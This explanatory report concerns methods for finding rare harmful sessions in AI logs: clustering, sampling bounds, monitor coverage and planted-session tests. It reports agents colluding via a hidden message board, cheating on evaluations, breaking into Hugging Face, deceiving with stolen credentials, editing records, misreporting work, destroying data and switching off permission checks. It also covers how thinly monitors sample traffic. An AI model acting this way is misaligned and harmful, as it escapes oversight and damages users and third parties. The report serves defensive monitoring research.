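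Systems that summarise agent sessions may cover only part of a long one. Min and colleagues adapted Clio's method to study Claude Code and OpenClaw. Some sessions were so long that the agent's software had condensed the earlier part to free up space, and for these the model described only what happened before the first condensation. The description would therefore omit anything dangerous the agent did later. Hodoscope avoids this by describing each action separately, and Zhong and colleagues keep the original record attached, so a reviewer who finds an odd action can open the record.

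### Summarising one user at a time

Anthropic's other system, hierarchical summarisation, groups sessions by user instead of by subject. Sumers and colleagues introduced it in February 2025 to monitor computer use. A model first reduces each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result.

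A model can then read hundreds of these summaries at once, typically all from one user, and write a report on that user's activity. The report divides the activity into types, discusses possible harms, and cites representative interactions as evidence. The instructions define several levels of harm with examples, and the model assigns the case a level, which determines whether a person should review it.

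This arrangement works much better for rare dangers than a minimum cluster size does. In the example log, one dangerous session is 0.01% of the total. If its user had 20 sessions, that session is 5% of what the model reads for the report, however many other users there are. The cited interactions serve as representative sequences, but the model picks them because they bear on possible harm, not because they are typical. If reviewers agree that a report looks worrying, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions, so they don't depend entirely on the model's choice.

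Harm spread thinly over many accounts is harder to find this way because each user's report may look ordinary. Sumers and colleagues therefore see the system as a complement to Clio, which analyses activity across users.

The second model reads only what the first one wrote, so it depends on the quality of those summaries. Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions, including some from its own testers. They rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor faults, and Sumers and colleagues don't say how many summaries the staff rated. At a 2% failure rate, 20,000 of every million summaries would be seriously incomplete. For rare dangers, it matters a great deal whether those omissions are random or tend to involve steps that a user has disguised.

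The system can also flag dangers that nobody has described to it. It flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which weren't among the harms listed in its instructions, although the instructions also told the model to report anything else that was clearly harmful. This is encouraging, but the attempts may not have been a real threat. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst behaviour that Sumers and colleagues report is a little advertising spam, which suggests that testers made the attempts. Explosives are also easier to recognise than an unfamiliar danger, since any capable model knows that they are harmful.

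### A test on harmful computer tasks

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested monitoring more systematically in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave nine models 52 harmful tasks, such as stealing login keys, switching off a firewall or deleting system logs, to carry out on an isolated computer. Four models then acted as monitors, judging whether the agents' activity was malicious.

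On average, the monitors caught 77% of the harmful tasks. They did better on a comparison set of plainly malicious requests, such as writing fake news, probably because a single answer is easier to interpret than a series of commands. More context could help or mislead them. In one task, an agent secretly copied a user's pictures to another folder for later theft. A monitor given only the commands classified them as harmless, but it detected the threat when it was also given the task and the agent's reasoning. In another, an agent overloaded a processor to force a shutdown, and the monitor misclassified this as a legitimate stress test when the agent's reasoning was included.

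Summarising the steps and then judging the summaries improved detection by up to 13%, and the gain was larger for the newer of two Claude monitors. This supports the method Sumers and colleagues used, although the agents had at most 15 steps by default and usually finished in 8 to 10. A 70-step session with one dangerous command would be a harder test.

The benchmark measures only the share of harmful tasks that a monitor catches, so a monitor that flagged every session would score 100%. Tian and colleagues don't report how often their monitor flagged harmless work. In the example log, catching 13 more of every 100 dangerous sessions would mean catching only one or two more of the ten. If summarising also led the monitor to flag an extra 1% of ordinary sessions, it would add about 100 false alarms.

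## How have rare harmful sessions been found in practice?

Investigators of real logs don't know how many harmful sessions there are or where to look, whereas the designers of a benchmark of harmful tasks know which sessions are harmful and can count how many a monitor misses. Three investigations published in 2026 still found harmful sessions in real logs, among chatbot conversations, coding sessions and the runs of agents that attacked another company. In each case, it matters whether the sessions people studied were chosen by how typical they were, by a search term, or by a score given to every session.

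### Conversations that distort a user's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a log seldom shows what the user did afterwards. In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.

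The analysis had four stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make them more likely, such as the user's vulnerability or attachment to the assistant.
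3. The larger model summarised the relevant behaviour at each level of severity.
4. Clio's method clustered these summaries, and a model described each cluster.

Conversations were therefore selected by score before clustering. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three severe kinds, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Someone who read 50 conversations at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing at least one such case.

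Clustering then showed what kinds of conversations had been rated harmful. For reality distortion, 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe formed 132 clusters. In one, the assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user, with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, users claimed to be prophets or gods and the assistant agreed. A cluster from the study of distorted actions contained romantic messages that the assistant had scripted word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. If Clio had clustered all 1.5 million conversations by subject, a conversation about persecution by colleagues might well have ended up among ordinary workplace disputes.

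Clustering also revealed a fault in the ratings. One of the four conditions was that the user treats the assistant as a superior. In the second most common pattern among 539 conversations with this rating, users did the reverse and made the assistant call them "Master".

But the clusters of flagged conversations leave out any that the first stage wrongly discarded. In a validation test, the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating. If it missed severe reality distortion at the same rate, the true figure would be about 0.084% rather than 0.076%. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale because it accepts a severe rating for a conversation that the human rated moderate. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000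 as severe, those errors would make up two thirds of the 0.076%.

The first stage also removed users with malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues think an assistant shouldn't empower them. This exclusion suits their research question, but it would also have removed a user trying to buy explosives.

User complaints would have been a poor way to find these conversations. In separate data on conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up than average.

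### Coding sessions in which the developer objected

Complaints are more useful in software development, where developers often notice quickly when something goes wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used developers' complaints to find misalignment in 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 public repositories. They counted an episode as misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back.

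GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. It recorded every episode with supporting quotations. The model saw the developer's messages in full but only the beginning and end of long agent turns. The limit per agent turn fell from 5,000 characters in short sessions to 500 in very long ones. When Tang and colleagues repeated this step on 30 sessions without shortening any turns, the two runs shared 81.8% of their episodes.

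The first pass produced 29,896 episodes. A second pass by the same model rejected nearly half of them and left 16,118, or about 78 for every 100 sessions. In 58% of the rejected records, the first pass had flagged a fault by the agent that couldn't be confirmed or ruled out from the log. Most often, it had marked a task as not done when the agent might have done it outside the recorded chat. In most of the other rejected records, it had flagged behaviour that the developer seemed to accept.

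Two experts checked 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. For completeness, annotators gave the system an average of 1.77 out of 2 on a sample of 30 sessions. The agents had most often broken an explicit instruction, misunderstood what the developer wanted, or misreported their own work. Few episodes did any lasting harm:

| Consequence | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Lost effort or trust only | 90.50% |
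| System damage, easily reversed | 8.44% |
| Impossible to tell from the log | 0.91% |
| No cost | 0.08% |
| System damage, hard to reverse | 0.07% |

The last row represents 11 episodes, so at most one session in 1,870 contained such damage. In one, an agent meant to help with passwordless login repeatedly changed a cloud configuration and destroyed existing user data. In another, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't committed.

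The count of 11 is quite uncertain. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's severity labels matched the experts' agreed labels on only 64%, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other on 71%. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, repeated the whole procedure on 500 sessions, hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes, but that limit is almost thirty times as high as 0.07%.

Some failures leave no trace in these logs, because developers may discard the agent's work or repair it by hand without saying so, and the logs often omit the state of the project. In 27% of the episodes, the log showed a failure but not its cause. Relying on complaints is a more serious problem for safety, because it misses any harm that the developer doesn't notice. For example, if an agent stole access keys while successfully fixing a bug, the developer would probably not complain.

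Misalignment tended to recur within a repository, which helps a reviewer decide what to read next. After a session with misalignment, the next session in the same repository also contained some 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without it.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

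In the evaluation, each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which should have had no contact with one another. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks often looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board that one of them had set up inside a store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

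OpenAI selected the transcripts by text search, and the choice of search terms made a large difference to what it found. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, most of which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's infrastructure. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched the evaluation's transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's name and found 1,196. The name worked well as a search term because it was unusual and agents had to use it to reach the board. But this search was possible only once the name was known, and OpenAI ran it a month after the attack.

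Wijk and colleagues used random samples to check and describe this collection. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and had a model look for their authors. For 93 messages, the model found the exact action that had sent the message, and for six more it found a likely author, so the collection evidently included nearly all the agents that mattered. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

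Early on, the investigators also had a model check between 10 and 30 random transcripts for particular behaviours. They later replaced this with twelve sweeps. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, listed the passages that showed it, and rated them from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest. One sweep, for agents that had tried to warn a human, found none that had done so and between three and six that had briefly considered it. Even if there were six such agents in about 1,300 transcripts, a random sample of 30 would have had only a 13% chance of including any.

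The investigators spent about $400,000 on model use over six days. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also covered analysis of the board's messages. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, examining all of them at this price would have cost about $9 million. Clio costs about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

### When would a medoid have shown the message board?

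Wijk and colleagues didn't calculate medoids, so any answer is an inference from the arithmetic for the example log. Suppose there were 30,000 agents, of which 1,200 used the board and the rest fell into 100 types of task with 288 agents each. As before, agents of the same type are 10 apart and agents of different types 40 apart. If the board's users form a group of their own, 40 from all the others, the savings from giving that group a medoid are as follows:

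| Agents using the board | Distance between them | Saving from a medoid for the board | Saving from a medoid for a type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 10 | 36,010 | 8,650 |
| 1,200 | 35 | 6,035 | 8,650 |
| 76 | 10 | 2,290 | 8,650 |

In the first row, the board's users make up 4% of the log, enough for one of the first medoids to represent them. They are far more common than the rare sessions considered so far.

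Some of the agents coordinated others or recruited volunteers for risky experiments, and many specialised in one part of the attack. The second row covers the case where this variety kept them almost as far from each other as from everyone else. All 100 types of task would then get a medoid before the agents did.

The third row describes the board six hours after its first message, when 76 agents had posted. A summary then would have been much more valuable because the attack was still more than two days away, but the group was too small to get an early medoid.

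Even if many agents used the board, the labels could also have failed to separate them into their own group. The agents had been assigned to break into software, and they sent messages by creating folders in the package store. With labels such as "run command" and "fetch package", a board user might have looked like any other agent with the same task. In that case, as with the access key thefts, medoids would have been no better at finding a board user than reading sessions at random.

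If a summary had included an agent that used the board, a reader would almost certainly have noticed the problem. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew joined the attack. The transcript would also have contained the board's name, which the reader could then have searched for.

A random sample of 50 transcripts would have had an 87% chance of including at least one of the 1,200, but only a 12% chance when there were 76.

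### Published advice on choosing transcripts

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends combining random samples with transcripts chosen deliberately, such as transcripts of different lengths, from each score category, or from tasks where repeated attempts gave very different scores. For agents, it suggests looking at runs that ended in errors or came close to a limit, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. Analysts can save time by reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of an important moment.

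It also advises taking extra samples from categories that are uncommon but important, such as mental health crises. In Sharma and colleagues' data, software development made up about 40% of conversations, and under 1% of these had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about 40 about software, probably with no such case among them, while 40 conversations about relationships and lifestyle would include about three. An analyst who oversamples some categories has to correct for it before estimating an overall rate.

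The UK AI Security Institute studied 6,390 runs in which nine models attempted cybersecurity tasks. Its staff read some failed runs, noticed that certain models refused to do the work, and then plotted the length of every run. About 30% of one model's runs were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those runs were refusals. Even a crude measure like length can therefore help a reader find a problem, at least when the problem is this common.

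The institute's staff concluded that they should have planned their manual reading to put a statistical bound on how common each problem was. They also recommend scanning all transcripts instead of a subset and checking the results by more than one method. In each of their own scans, they asked a model one question about every message in 90 long, failed runs, which cost about £30. At that rate, asking one question about all 6,390 runs would cost at most around £2,100.

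Keyword searches cost even less to run, but they are better at finding names than behaviour. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" in the worked example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* found only a few refusals, because models phrase refusals in many different ways.

The same guide recommends reading some of the sessions that a scanner did not flag, to find out what it misses. This takes a lot of reading when the behaviour is rare. If the screening model in the study of Claude conversations discarded most of the log and missed a tenth of the severe cases of reality distortion, a reviewer would have to read roughly 12,000 discarded conversations to find one missed case. For rare behaviour, the guide therefore suggests running a broader scanner first and reviewing by hand what it flags.

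### How reliable are models as readers?

Models are best at detecting behaviour in transcripts when it is explicit. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a scanner for refusals agreed with human labels in 99% of 400 samples. Long transcripts are harder, and the UK AI Security Institute got more reliable results when its scanner read one message at a time than when it read the whole transcript. However, reading messages separately may miss a harmful sequence, since a message in it can be harmless on its own.

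Scanners also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Requiring them to cite the relevant passage helps, but a scanner can quote accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. When the two experts checked the 200 coding episodes, every quotation was genuine, but about 14 of the episodes were not misalignment.

Small changes to the instructions can alter the results considerably. When Tang and colleagues removed the definitions of common errors from the instructions for their second pass, the share of episodes that the model accepted rose from 56% to 74%. They checked 30 of the newly accepted episodes and found that 27 were false.

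The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a much harder test, and the AI analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A first sweep for deception also missed that agents had altered small parts of some records.

The analysts' summaries were sometimes too charitable as well. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and gave it an innocent-looking description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. Such mistakes are particularly bad in a search for rare dangers, because a reader who sees only the summary has no reason to open the transcript.

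Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but people couldn't have read that much material in six days. The investigators noticed no specific case of their AI analysts lying, but they couldn't rule out that the analysts had misled them on purpose. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

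The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and even with their help, the investigators did not have time to read much of the final results from three of their twelve sweeps.

### Where representative sessions fit

None of the three investigations selected sessions because they were typical:

| Investigation | What selected the sessions | What the investigators knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
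| Sharma and colleagues | A score on every conversation that passed the screen | Which kinds of distortion to look for |
| Tang and colleagues | A model's reading of every session | That a developer's objection marks a failure |
| Wijk and colleagues | A text search, then scores on every transcript it found | The name of the message board |

All of these searches started with a description of the problem, so they are weak evidence about dangers that nobody has described. Published papers also cover only the searches that someone ran.

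Representative cases became useful after the harmful sessions had been separated from the rest. Descriptions of clusters of Claude conversations summarised thousands of ratings as a few recognisable patterns, and showed that one rating was detecting the wrong behaviour. Tang and colleagues built their categories of misalignment by first reading 100 random episodes, then having a model label the rest. They reviewed ten episodes from each subcategory and revised the definitions until no more changes were needed.

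Medoids could do the same job. Twenty medoids from the 1,140 conversations rated severe would show a reviewer the main kinds, including any large group the model had rated severe by mistake. The reviewer could use the remaining reading time to check a random sample of the conversations the model had judged harmless, which would include any severe ones it missed.

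## What does a summary with nothing alarming in it prove?

A reviewer who reads a random sample of sessions and finds nothing dangerous can put an upper limit on how common dangerous sessions are. The calculation reverses the one for meeting a rare session in random reading. If a share p of the log is dangerous, a random sample of n sessions contains none of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

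(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Random sessions read, none dangerous | Upper limit on the rate | Dangerous sessions this allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The confidence level is 95%, which means if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one sample in twenty would be clean. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so a limit of one in a thousand requires about 4,600 sessions instead of 3,000. The limit applies only to the log the sample came from, not to next month's traffic or a new model.

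### Why the rule fails for medoids

The formula assumes that every session had the same chance of being read. Medoids don't meet this condition, because the algorithm chooses them for being close to other sessions.

A summary can contain nothing alarming even when almost half the log is dangerous. Suppose we take the 9,990 ordinary sessions of the example log, 222 in each of 45 types, and replace 110 sessions of every type with thefts. Within each type, ordinary sessions are still 10 apart, thefts are 10 apart, and each theft is 12 from each ordinary session. An ordinary session's distances to the rest of its type then add up to 2,430 and a theft's to 2,434, so the medoid of every type is an ordinary session. Someone who wrongly applied the rule of three to these 45 harmless medoids would conclude that the rate of dangerous sessions was below 7%.

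A clean set of medoids can also support a tighter limit on the number of dangerous sessions than a random sample, but only with extra assumptions. If all the dangerous sessions form one compact group at distance 120 from everything else, the group gets one of the 45 medoids once it has 61 members. A clean summary then means the group has at most 60 sessions, about 0.6% of the log. To use this limit, the operator has to know how far the dangerous sessions are from the ordinary ones and from each other, without having seen any dangerous sessions.

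### Dangers that the reader doesn't recognise

Random sampling doesn't help if the reader looks straight at a dangerous session and thinks it is harmless. If a reader recognises a dangerous session with probability r, a clean sample limits the rate of *recognisable* danger, r · p, to 3/n. The limit on the true rate is therefore

p ≈ 3/(r · n)

The monitors that Tian and colleagues tested caught 77% of harmful computer tasks on average. If a reader catches the same share (r = 0.77), 3,000 clean sessions support a limit of 0.13%, slightly above the 0.1% that perfect detection would give. At r = 0.1 the limit is 1%, and at r = 0 no number of clean sessions can set a limit. The value of r is close to zero for purchases of explosive precursors, and it would be for any act that an agent had edited out of its own record.

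The value of r also differs between dangers, so a figure measured on stolen login keys is weak evidence of how often a reader would notice an agent quietly weakening a safety test.

### Sessions that nobody examined

A summary cannot reveal an event in a session that a monitor never examined, however its representatives are chosen. If the monitor examines a random 5% of some class of traffic, it misses any given event in that class 95% of the time. With k independent events, the chance of missing all of them is 0.95^k.

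Some AI companies do examine their own agents' work this thinly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of models. A post on a cybersecurity blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the sampling rates. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, and it covers all outputs with extended thinking from common agent software. Other classes of traffic get much less attention:

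| Internal traffic | Share examined | Chance of missing a single event | Events needed for a 95% chance of examining at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | 25% | 75% | 11 |
| Outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% | 95% | 59 |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 99.8% | about 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 99.98% | about 15,000 |

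The calculations in the last two columns treat each monitor separately and optimistically assume that it recognises every dangerous event it reads. Long sessions can improve the odds of finding a dangerous step, because an agent's software usually resends the earlier steps with each new call, and a monitor that reads the whole prompt may find the step in a later call. If 70 more calls follow the step and the monitor samples each call independently at 0.2%, the chance of examining the step rises from 0.2% to 13%. After a second stage of filtering, about 50 trajectories a week reach human reviewers.

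Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the company hadn't said how often an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container in the past year. If a monitor sampled 0.2% of a class of traffic and found no such events, that class could still contain up to about 1,500 of them.

These rates may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most capable models. For an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the risk report, so they did not check its claims against logs. Anthropic's *Measurements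 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish a measure of how well it oversees agents' actions.

Other sessions leave no record to sample. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

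A record can also be empty because the detector was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap. According to the blog post, the setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. A summary of flagged sessions from that period would have been empty whatever the contractors had typed. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

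Anthropic's search for agents that had broken into outside systems initially missed an incident because the scan left out some relevant transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in July found three incidents. An AI agent had helped find transcripts for the scan, but it missed a set in which models also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it picked out. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

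### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each session was dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a clean test by measuring how close each harmless result came to being harmful. A model's answers vary at random, so the same request may get a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. The elicitation probability of a request x, written p(x), is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

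Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n reaches:

P(p(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

Q(1,000) is then roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among 1,000 requests. A test of 1,000 requests can estimate it directly, but Q(100,000) has to come from extrapolation. For this, Jones and colleagues turn each probability into a score that rises with it:

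ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, its logarithm is then close to a straight line for high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative, since fewer requests reach higher scores. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

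ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

It follows that every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log Q by the same factor. For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000. In base 10, −log Q has dropped from 6 to 4, so the factor is 2/3, and the line continues as follows:

| Requests | −log₁₀ Q | Highest elicitation probability |
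|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

If each of 1,000 test requests were answered once, the test would almost certainly produce no harmful answers in this case. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3% on the average rate of harmful answers, while the forecast predicts a request that gets a harmful answer one time in 60.

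Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

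The difference between the two methods was greater when they forecast how many requests would exceed a threshold that hardly any test request had reached. With 1,000 test requests, the Gumbel method was off by a factor of about six on average, and the bell curve by a factor of more than 10,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which a computer can read directly from the model. This takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Another experiment varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error was 5 percentage points, or 14 on questions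 where none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer more likely than not.

The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put new models to new uses. They also point out that a fit to ten scores depends heavily on which requests are in the test, and that their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. A company with billions of requests would have to extrapolate further.

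The method faces more obstacles with agent logs. Someone has to define the behaviour in advance and estimate how likely each session was to go wrong. Repeating a chat request is easy, but repeating a 70-step session thousands of times would take a lot of computing and a copy of every system the agent touched. The starting sessions would also have to be a random sample, not medoids, because the forecast depends on the ten most extreme cases. The method also doesn't apply when the user's purpose is dangerous but the model's answer is ordinary.

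### Planting dangerous sessions

An operator can measure how strongly a clean summary suggests that a log is safe by adding known dangerous sessions to the log and checking whether they appear in the summary. The test needs a real log, because results on an invented one depend on its structure, such as how many types of ordinary session it contains.

The planted sessions can come from agents that carry out harmful tasks in a sealed copy of the usual environment. The operator controls the distance by varying how many steps of an ordinary 70-step session are replaced with harmful ones. At a substitution cost of 2, replacing six steps moves the session by up to 12, replacing twenty moves it by up to 40, and replacing sixty moves it by up to 120. Adding 1, 10 or 100 such sessions to a log of about 10,000 gives rates of roughly one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100, which makes nine combinations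 of distance and rate.

For each combination, a reviewer who doesn't know which sessions are planted reads the 50 that the summary selects. Other reviewers read 50 chosen at random, 50 chosen farthest-first, and 50 flagged by a classifier run on every session. The operator records how often a planted session was among the 50, and how often the reviewer recognised it. If planted sessions aren't being selected, the operator needs a different selection rule or different labels. If they are selected but go unrecognised, the operator needs better reviewers.

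If one session in 1,000 is planted, a reviewer who reads 50 sessions at random should have about a 5% chance of seeing a planted one. If a classifier matched GPT-5.4-mini's best result in Zhong and colleagues' tests, reading 50 of its roughly 500 flagged sessions at random would raise that chance to about 59%. The classifier would first have to process all 10,000 sessions, so a fair comparison should also include what the models cost.

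Planted dangerous sessions may stand out because of their origin, for instance if they all share a date or an unusual file path. The operator should therefore also plant harmless sessions made in the same way, and doubt the result if these surface just as often. Whoever designs the labels shouldn't know which dangers will be planted. The operator should add the planted sessions before applying any sampling, filtering or minimum cluster size, since each can remove them.

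The test also needs about 100 repetitions for each combination to measure the success rate to within ten percentage points. A summary would have to succeed in 59 tries out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds more than 95% of the time. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, which by the same calculation shows only that it catches more than about 47% of such cases. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because all four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner.

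Published experiments cover parts of this design. Zhong and colleagues' comparison of selection rules left out medoids and used benchmarks where cheating was far more common than one in 1,000. Clio's test on synthetic chats checked only broad subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic attacks and check whether their monitors flag them. This resembles the classifier's part of the test, but a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before a person reads it.

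An operator who has measured how often a summary shows dangerous sessions can calculate how much a clean summary should lower their estimate of the risk. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the log contains a group of ten dangerous sessions of a kind they have tested. If the summary shows such groups 90% of the time, a clean one lowers the chance to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. Reading fifty random sessions and finding them all clean lowers it from 20% to only about 19%. If the summary method never shows such groups, a clean summary leaves the chance at 20%.
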